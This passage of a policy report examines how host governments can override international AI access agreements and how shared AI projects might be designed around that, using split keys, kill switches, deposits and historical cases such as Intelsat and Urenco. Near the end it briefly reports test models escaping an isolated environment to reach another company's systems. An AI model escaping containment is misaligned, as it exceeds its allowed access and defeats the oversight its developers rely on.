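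Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, reply that the Constitution's framers adopted the traditional rule against entrenchment, and that a bare majority could use entrenchment to make what amounts to a constitutional amendment. They would generally allow entrenchment only when it is symmetric, meaning that passing a measure takes the same supermajority as repealing it. They argue that the higher bar for passage should produce better laws, which makes up for the risk that bad ones will be hard to repeal.

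The United States can leave a treaty more easily than it can join one, since joining takes two-thirds of the Senate and, in practice, the president can withdraw alone. In December 2023 Congress tried to correct this for NATO by barring the president from withdrawing without either the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an Act of Congress. A president might argue that this law unconstitutionally restricts his control of foreign policy.

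The democratic case for keeping government powers free of binding commitments is particularly strong where facts change quickly. Posner and Vermeule concede that an entrenched law prevents a later majority from using what it has learned. A Congress that exempted all AI models from export controls in 2026 would be deciding about the models of 2036, whose abilities nobody can predict. Voters in 2036 would have had no say in the decision. *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert 2019) describes the general tension between reliance and predictability on one side and democratic majorities on the other.

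But this argument is much weaker against a promise to pay. The later Congress can still act on what it has learned, but it can't make someone else bear the cost. Souter thought the government would suffer too if it could easily escape its contracts, because it would lose credibility in negotiations and have to pay more for its agreements. Allies deciding whether to depend on American AI for ten years, for example, might demand better terms to cover that risk, or buy elsewhere. The best compromise is probably to leave the powers intact and make promises of compensation firm.

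### Limits that slow a government down

Legislatures can also make a power harder to use without giving it up. How well these limits work depends mostly on who enforces them.

A sunset date restrains a government if someone other than the official using the power has to renew it. The Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and each renewal gives members a chance to narrow it, as some tried to do in 2026 (Section 2). The yearly limit on IEEPA emergencies is much weaker because the president can renew them himself (Section 4).

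Required findings are useful when a judge can compare them with the evidence, as the California court did when it cancelled one of the Pentagon's two exclusions of Anthropic. When no court can review a finding, as in most export control decisions, it is closer to a formality. It may still help a little, because an official has to sign it and it can cause embarrassment later.

In 1985, after the dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline (Section 7), Congress protected existing contracts from foreign-policy export controls. The president could use those controls to stop deliveries under such contracts only after certifying to Congress that a breach of the peace posed a serious and direct threat to US strategic interests. The rule would have been a good model for the partners, but it did not cover controls imposed for national security, and presidents could use IEEPA instead. The 2018 export control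 law does not seem to contain a similar rule.

Reporting rules are even weaker. A report to Congress rarely stops government action, but it can give the partners an official explanation to challenge and show which agency to negotiate with. Reports are most useful if they are public and due soon after the order.

A waiting period would help the partners most, because even 30 days would let them test an older model or move work elsewhere. It is also the limit governments are most likely to get around in a crisis. The Pentagon used an urgent procedure to exclude Anthropic before it had a chance to respond. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' notice before the president could begin to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory to observe military activity. The administration began the process in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department later concluded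 that the requirement was unconstitutional.

Finally, a law can require any later law overriding it to mention it by name. The National Emergencies Act has such a clause. Posner and Vermeule regard these clauses as partial entrenchment, because Congress can still repeal the law by a simple majority but cannot do so by accident. Such a clause would reduce the risk that a broad new AI law cancels the partners' exemption without anyone in Congress noticing.

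### What the partners could ask Washington to promise

The partners are unlikely to get a promise that the US government will never interfere. They have a better chance with a promise of payment that Congress has authorised and limited.

Under the assumptions in Section 8, replacing lost service costs 50% more than the agreement's price. If the developer refunds its fees, the partners' extra cost is about $820,000 for each day without any service. The government could promise to pay the partners that amount for each day that one of its orders cuts them off, and proportionately less for a partial interruption.

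| Interruption | US government's payment |
|---|---|
| Export order that stops all service for 18 days | $15 million |
| Production order that takes 80% of the cluster for nine months | $180 million |
| Complete loss for a year | $300 million |

Congress could therefore cap the promise at $300 million a year. If the only risk were a 5% chance each year of the nine-month production order, the promise would cost taxpayers an average of about $9 million a year. That is 1.5% of what the partners pay the developer, which seems a modest price for making a ten-year agreement more attractive to allies.

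Following *Winstar*, the contract should leave the government free to use its powers but state plainly that it will pay if it does, whether or not the measure is public and general. That should satisfy both Souter's reasoning and Scalia's. Setting the payment at a fixed daily sum would also avoid the kind of dispute over losses that kept Glendale in court for years. Because the partners are foreign governments, the contract should name a court or arbitrator that can hear their claim.

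They could also ask for a statutory exemption from licensing for named public bodies, such as their tax offices and hospital systems. Congress would be more likely to agree if officials could suspend the exemption for a specific model after making a written finding. The suspension could end after 60 days unless Congress extended it. That limit would not have shortened the 18-day order in June, but it would prevent a temporary measure from lasting most of the contract.

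The partners need similar promises from one another. Dutch law already provides compensation if a minister's order causes damage, so the two partners that depend on the Rotterdam copy could ask the Netherlands to agree in advance on how to calculate that compensation. They could also ask for a share of the 3,000 accelerators in a crisis, but a Dutch government facing a shortage in its own hospitals might keep the accelerators and pay compensation instead.

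## Designing shared AI governance with overrides in mind

A promise of payment compensates the partners in the access agreement for lost service but does not keep the service running. Several proposals for governing AI across borders would instead give other countries a share in owning, running or inspecting it. But the staff, chips and model weights would still have to be in some country, so every proposal depends on the host state choosing not to use its override powers against the project.

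### Why other countries want a share

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI "middle power" as a jurisdiction with no developers of leading-edge models. A middle power cannot regulate these models while they are being built, but it can set conditions for their use in its own market.

That influence was of little use during the June export order. Politicians as different as France's Gabriel Attal and the Netherlands' Geert Wilders responded by calling for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts asked Washington to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The Atlantic Council reports that African governments learned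 of the order from the news.

Building a national alternative is too expensive for most countries. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Even at the lower rate, a country that can just afford to keep up today would need eight times as much in three years. They think most countries can realistically control where and how they run models, but cannot train models at the leaders' pace. Their recommendations include negotiated guarantees of access and regional groups that pool their resources.

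They also suggest open-weight models as a hedge, because nobody can withdraw a copy once it has been downloaded. These models are somewhat less capable, however. In July 2026, British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models, tested with their safeguards off, averaged 28.5. A government that relied on a Chinese model might also face US pressure to stop using it.

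### Four proposals and their hosts

| Proposal | What it needs the host state not to do |
|---|---|
| Jointly owned developer | Take over the data centres or weights, or forbid delivery to the co-owners |
| "CERN for AI" | Requisition the laboratory, or cut off its chips and foreign staff |
| International agency with inspectors | Keep inspectors out, or use chip licences for purposes of its own |
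| Company promise to share benefits or access | Freeze the payments, forbid foreign access or take control of the company |

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, have developed the first proposal in the most detail. They want to apply the model of Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network, to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks.

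MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) includes a draft treaty. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would agree to train the largest models only with the project's approval, and the project would hire one or more companies to do the work. MacAskill says many of the details are probably wrong and offers them mainly for others to improve.

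The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, the other founders 15% between them, and countries that follow the rules 10%. Others could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders. Forethought's reasoning is that allies can get most of the benefit of a shared project from influence over a few important decisions.

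The draft's voting rules have a gap because companies could buy shares but could not vote. If companies bought the full 23% and the votes attached to those shares disappeared, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. It would then meet the two-thirds threshold alone, and only the need for the other founders' agreement would restrain it.

A "CERN for AI" would be a public research laboratory modelled on the European particle physics centre, where each member state has one vote. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared the EU's plans for large shared AI data centres to CERN. CERN's founding treaty excludes military work and requires it to publish its results, so a host country would gain little by seizing it. An AI laboratory would be far more tempting to seize. It would also depend on American chips, so even a laboratory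 in Europe would need the US not to block their export.

The international agency would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that the agency could monitor national rules on the largest training runs, and that only countries it had certified could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this is practical because so few companies make what AI needs. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries control jointly has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

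This plan relies on an override power for enforcement, because chip-exporting countries would have to refuse licences to countries that broke the rules. They would also have to grant licences to countries that complied, which may be harder. A government that has offered chip licences in return for a share of revenue (Section 6) might not want to let an agency in another country decide who gets them.

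A company's promise to share benefits depends least on other governments because the company can make it alone. It is also easy to override. If a developer pledged part of its profits to a foreign health fund, its own government could block the payments under a declared emergency, although it would have little reason to (Section 1).

### Intelsat's votes and America's rockets

In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements two years later. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that votes were based on each member's expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. Its share could not fall below 50.5% as other countries joined.

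The allies still had some control. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share, so at least some European countries had to agree. For decisions on matters such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

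Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969. The United States kept its promise to renegotiate the interim terms. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, the US vote could not exceed 40%, and COMSAT gave up managing the system by 1979. Intelsat remained an intergovernmental body until its privatisation in 2001.

This is encouraging evidence that a dominant country will sometimes give up control it has promised to share. But the United States had several reasons for restraint that might not apply to AI. It wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it needed other countries to host ground stations. Its armed forces also had their own satellites for classified messages, so they did not need to take over Intelsat's in a crisis. AI companies, by contrast, sell much the same models to armies and tax offices, and a data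 centre can serve either.

The US government also controlled all the rockets that could launch Intelsat's satellites. It used that control against a competitor in the early 1970s, when France and West Germany asked it to launch their Symphonie communications satellites. The US government agreed only on the condition that they not use the satellites commercially. European governments then paid for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. A shared AI developer that relied on one country's chips would be in a similar position to Symphonie's owners, but building a new chip industry would probably take longer than building a rocket.

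### Fuel for the Tarapur reactors

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to a nuclear power station at Tarapur, near Bombay. General Electric built the station's two reactors, which needed a type of fuel that India could not make. In return, India promised to use only American fuel there and to accept safeguards (checks that nobody was diverting the material to weapons).

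India tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 1978, with 15 years left on the agreement, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. After a transition period, the act banned nuclear fuel exports to countries like India unless they accepted international safeguards at all their nuclear facilities. India had agreed to safeguards at Tarapur but refused them elsewhere.

President Carter approved one more shipment in 1980 after the US nuclear regulator refused to license it. The House voted to block the shipment, but the Senate allowed it by a margin of two votes. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, so the power station kept running.

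The American promise to supply fuel had failed well before its term ended. The reactors kept running because another country could make the same fuel and because India had bargaining power. India argued that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India would no longer have to follow the agreement's restrictions on the used fuel, which contained plutonium. Washington had a strong interest in avoiding that argument.

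The partners in the access agreement have much less leverage than India. If the developer stops serving them, they can stop paying, but this hurts the developer more than the government that ordered the cutoff. They would have more leverage if the US government also valued one of their promises, such as a promise to keep certain chips from its rivals, and that promise ended when the service did.

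### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey joined the American-led F-35 fighter programme in 2002 and planned to buy about 100 of the aircraft. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for it. On 12 July 2019 Turkey began receiving Russia's S-400 air-defence system, despite repeated American warnings that Russia could use it to learn how to detect the F-35. Five days later, the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the programme.

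Supplying parts had given Turkey some protection. The Pentagon expected to spend $500–600 million to find other suppliers, and Turkish companies went on delivering them for some time after the announcement. But Washington accepted the cost. It also kept the finished aircraft that Turkey had ordered, although Turkey said it had paid about $1.4 billion into the programme.

Turkey had already made its payments, so they gave it little leverage. This is another reason for members of a joint AI project not to pay far in advance (Section 8). The parts Turkey supplied were also replaceable, but a few suppliers in the AI supply chain have no substitute, at least for now. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

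### Urenco's three hosts

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 to enrich uranium together, using fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. Their company, Urenco, has a plant in each country. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it, and German energy companies own the rest. A committee of the three governments must agree unanimously before the company transfers its technology to anyone else.

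If one government seized its local plant, the other two would still have their own plants and the knowledge to build more. The seizing government would gain little it did not already have. This arrangement is probably the best historical model for partners that want to share a sensitive technology without trusting a single host. But the three countries are close allies, and none has tried to take over its plant, so nobody knows how the treaty would work in a serious dispute.

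The arrangement also had a serious security failure. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. More sites and suppliers meant more people who could steal the designs. The same risk applies to model weights, which are even easier to copy than machines.

Urenco later built a plant in New Mexico on "black box" terms, under which the United States gets the enriched uranium but not the knowledge of how to make the centrifuges. If the US government seized the plant, it could run the centrifuges until they wore out but would struggle to replace them. Hosted access to an AI model already works roughly this way, except that the developer and most of the computers are usually in the United States.

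### How long a promise might last

The Rotterdam example (Section 7) compared one host with two, and the same calculation works for three. The figures are again illustrative, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how often governments will override AI agreements. Each host still has an independent 5% chance of using an override in any year.

If a host's promise has a 95% chance of holding each year, it has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years (0.95^10). If three hosts can each stop the whole project, all three promises must last, and the chance falls to about 21% (0.95^30). Extra hosts help only if the project can continue without some of them.

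| Arrangement | Chance of ten years without a complete stop | With a shared 2% yearly risk as well |
|---|---|---|
| One host | 60% | 49% |
| Three hosts, and each can stop everything | 21% | 18% |
| Three hosts, and any two can keep it running | 93% | 76% |
| Three hosts, and any one can keep it running | 99.9% | 82% |

For the last two rows, the calculation counts a complete stop when too many hosts use an override in the same year, even if they do so months apart.

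The final column adds a 2% yearly chance of an event that stops every host at once, such as an American ban on spare parts for all three sites. This shared risk would remove most of the benefit of having three hosts. Once any two hosts can keep the service running, the partners would gain more from finding a second source of chips than from making each site fully self-sufficient.

The calculation also treats every override as a failure, even an order that lasts 18 days. A hospital system that could run on an older model for a month should count only interruptions longer than that, which would improve its odds. If the chance of such an interruption were 2% each year, a promise with a single host would have an 82% chance of lasting ten years.

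### Where to put the chips and the weights

A joint project could put its data centres in several countries so that no government could seize them all. MacAskill would put half of the computing power in the United States and spread the rest among the other founders. This would be slower and more expensive than one large site, partly because electricity in the United States is generally cheaper and its supply is easier to expand. Training one very large model across distant sites is also difficult, although the work of answering users' requests can easily be divided among them.

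The project should therefore decide what it wants to protect. If it loses its largest site, the remaining hosts can keep finished models running fairly well, but they cannot easily keep the next model on schedule. The United States could get around a 50-50 split by seizing the American half and hiring the project's engineers. Most of those engineers would probably already be in the United States if MacAskill's project hired American companies, as his examples suggest.

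Inspection can at least reveal when a host starts diverting chips. Belfield describes a method in which auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors learn whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. A host can refuse the checks, as North Korea did when it expelled nuclear inspectors in 2002, but the refusal warns the other members.

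### Split keys and kill switches

The project could also encrypt the weights and split the key into nine parts, so that any six could rebuild it but five would reveal nothing. If nine governments each held one part, the United States would need five others to cooperate, and any four governments could block access. MacAskill proposes something similar, in which each founding country holds part of the encrypted weights and two-thirds of the founders must agree to unlock them.

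Under this rule, the project keeps access even if a few founders refuse. If each of the nine founders had an independent 5% chance of refusing in any year, the project would have about a 99% chance of never losing access in ten years. If the project needed all nine parts, that chance would fall to about 1%.

But split keys protect stored weights much better than weights in use. A chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, so someone who seizes a working data centre may be able to copy them from its memory. Special hardware can make this harder, but a government with physical control and plenty of time has a good chance of succeeding. It could also order a domestic company to train a similar model instead. The keys would then give the other members some months, which might be enough time to negotiate, but not permanent protection. Split keys would also slow the project, because each new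 version or restart could need approval from six governments.

MacAskill would give leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches in the data centres, to guard against the United States taking full control. But if each of the nine leaders could use the switches alone and had a 1% chance of doing so wrongly in any year, the project would have only a 40% chance of lasting ten years without a false shutdown. Requiring three leaders to agree would be much safer.

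A host could try to defeat a remote switch by disconnecting the building before anyone used the switch. Designers can counter this by making the machines stop unless they keep receiving permission from abroad, perhaps once a day. But then a damaged undersea cable or a cyberattack could also shut them down.

### Making an override expensive

Members can discourage an override by controlling something the host needs. MacAskill suggests that allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment if the United States tried to build AGI alone. This threat would work slowly, since a country with a million accelerators can use them for years without new equipment. Withholding equipment would also hurt the allies' own companies, and Washington could respond with controls on the American parts inside it. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that allies may have less influence once the United States has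 enough chips.

Deposits are a more precise tool. Each host could place money in a bank in a neutral country and forfeit it to the other members if it seized or blocked the project. The host's legislature would have to provide the money, which would sit idle for years. A host that believed it was about to win a race for AGI would give up almost any deposit, so deposits work best against smaller temptations, such as borrowing the project's capacity during an ordinary shortage.

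The members could also sell shares widely, including to the host country's citizens and pension funds. A government that damaged the project would then hurt its own voters. But this would not stop a government that wanted the technology enough to compensate the shareholders.

### Immunity and automatic exit

A treaty could give the project legal immunity. The United Nations has this protection under a 1946 convention, which makes its buildings inviolable and its property immune from search, requisition and confiscation. Such immunity would directly address the production and requisition laws described earlier.

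Immunity can work even against a later statute. In 1987 Congress passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the UN in New York. In 1988 a federal judge refused to apply it to the mission because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to override the treaty on the UN's headquarters. The government did not appeal. A more explicit law would probably have overridden the treaty under the later-in-time rule (Section 9).

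Many international bodies in the United States get their immunity from a 1945 statute, which lets the president withdraw it. A shared AI project should insist that its immunity be written into its treaty and exempted from the treaty's security exception. A host government could respect that immunity and still stop the work by refusing visas or forbidding companies to sell the project chips and electricity. Immunity also creates a safety risk, because it could keep out a national regulator with good reason to inspect, or prevent people harmed by the project from suing it.

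Automatic exit rights would let members stop paying, recover their deposits and start running their own copies of the models when a host interferes, without waiting for a court. The trigger should be a measurable loss of service, because requiring a formal order would miss informal pressure. Seven days at less than half the promised capacity seems a more sensible threshold than a few hours, which might let members leave after an ordinary power cut.

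Members would need copies of the weights outside the host country for this, as with escrow (Section 8). Encryption would help protect those copies from theft, but US export rules treat releasing a decryption key much like releasing what it unlocks. The government could therefore forbid the developer from handing over the key once a dispute began. To avoid this, members would need to hold enough parts of the key to reconstruct it from the start, along with any licence required to hold them. The project would then have to trust members not to combine the parts early.

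### When an override makes people safer

All these designs treat the host's interference as the danger, but a host may have a good reason to interfere, for example if a model helps people make biological weapons or has begun to act outside its developer's control. An agreement that reliably prevented the host from stopping such a model would be worse than no agreement. Belfield argues that governments should halt large training runs that break the rules, and one of MacAskill's main reasons for a joint project is that it could slow or pause AI development at a dangerous stage. He thinks even a few months' delay could be hugely valuable.

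Existing override powers are not especially well suited to making AI safer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An export control on released models would not have prevented that. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk comes from how developers deploy and contain their models, and that regulators focus too much on the terms of public release. A power to inspect laboratories and stop unsafe tests would be more useful for safety than a power to cut off foreign customers.

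A shared agreement could preserve the host government's power to shut down a model while limiting its power to seize one. The best practical test of a shutdown order may be whether the host accepts the same restriction. If a model is too dangerous for anyone to use, the host's own ministries should lose access too. If they keep access while allies lose it, the order looks more like an attempt to gain an advantage.

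This test would sometimes be unfair to the host. In June the US government restored Mythos 5 first to organisations that protect American infrastructure, and defenders may reasonably need access to a dangerous tool before everyone else gets it. But allies have power grids and hospitals to defend too. The agreement could allow early access for defenders if allies' defenders got it on the same terms.

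### The Paris Call and the UN's proposal

Governments' existing shared commitments on AI are much weaker than any of these designs. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies as signatories and left the declaration open to more. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also includes Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI company leaders, according to allAfrica (2026).

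The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish non-sensitive results, and warn one another about serious incidents. Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

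The declaration contains no national-security exception and no promise by governments to limit their override powers. As a political statement, it hardly needs an exception. A signatory could seize a data centre or ban a model's export without breaking any of its specific promises. If anything, the text strengthens the host country's position, because developers must follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which for a developer in California means American authorities.

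The promise to share warnings could still help foreign customers. If a host had to tell its allies why it considered a model dangerous, they could judge whether its order was justified. But the United States has not signed, and it may itself limit what developers can share with other governments (Section 6).

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. He wants countries to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

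Guterres warned that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people. He is right about who builds and understands the technology, but the June order showed that one state could still switch off a leading company's newest models within hours. For most countries, power has moved to foreign companies and to the governments that can give those companies orders. None of the main elements of his proposed framework deals with those governments' power over the companies.

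At the Security Council, the UN chief discussed AI in targeting and nuclear command and warned that the line between civilian and military uses was blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That blurring makes it harder for countries to agree on limits to override powers. They could once promise to leave civilian satellites alone while their armies used separate ones, but a government can plausibly describe almost any leading AI model as a military asset.

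At the summit where Guterres made his proposal, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a foreign company's models in an emergency, and said this should be "a condition of the sale". The switch would protect Barbados from a harmful model, but it could not restore one that another government had withdrawn. The summit's proposal for regional pools of AI chips would help more in that case, provided the countries in each pool also had models to run.

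### Redesigning the access agreement

The three partners can use some of Intelsat's ideas, though they cannot create a new Intelsat. They already have a backup of 3,000 accelerators in Rotterdam. If the other two partners each hosted a similar site, the three would pay an extra $120 million a year at the agreement's prices, a fifth more than they pay now. If the US government stopped the main cluster, they would still have 9,000 accelerators, or 30% of their normal capacity. If one partner then kept its site for itself, the other two would share 6,000.

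Each site should store its own copy of the developer's older models (Section 7), such as those at least a year old, and any two partners should be able to unlock that copy together. If they could do so after seven days of badly reduced service, they would have a working model for the last 11 days of an interruption like the one in June, even if the order covered every model the developer hosted.

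The joint board has the same weakness as a project that any one of its three hosts can stop. If each partner can veto a release alone, and each has a 5% chance in any year of using its veto for reasons unrelated to safety, the board has only a 21% chance of going ten years without such a veto. Requiring two of the three partners to agree on a veto would raise that chance to 93%. The developer would probably prefer that rule, and might offer the partners better access to its test results in return.

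Finally, the partners could accept safety pauses in exchange for firmer protection against other government interventions. If the US government suspended a model for all users, including its own agencies, the partners could agree to wait up to 30 days before using their exit rights or claiming the daily payment proposed in Section 9. If American agencies kept access to the model, or took over the partners' accelerators, the payment would start on the first day.
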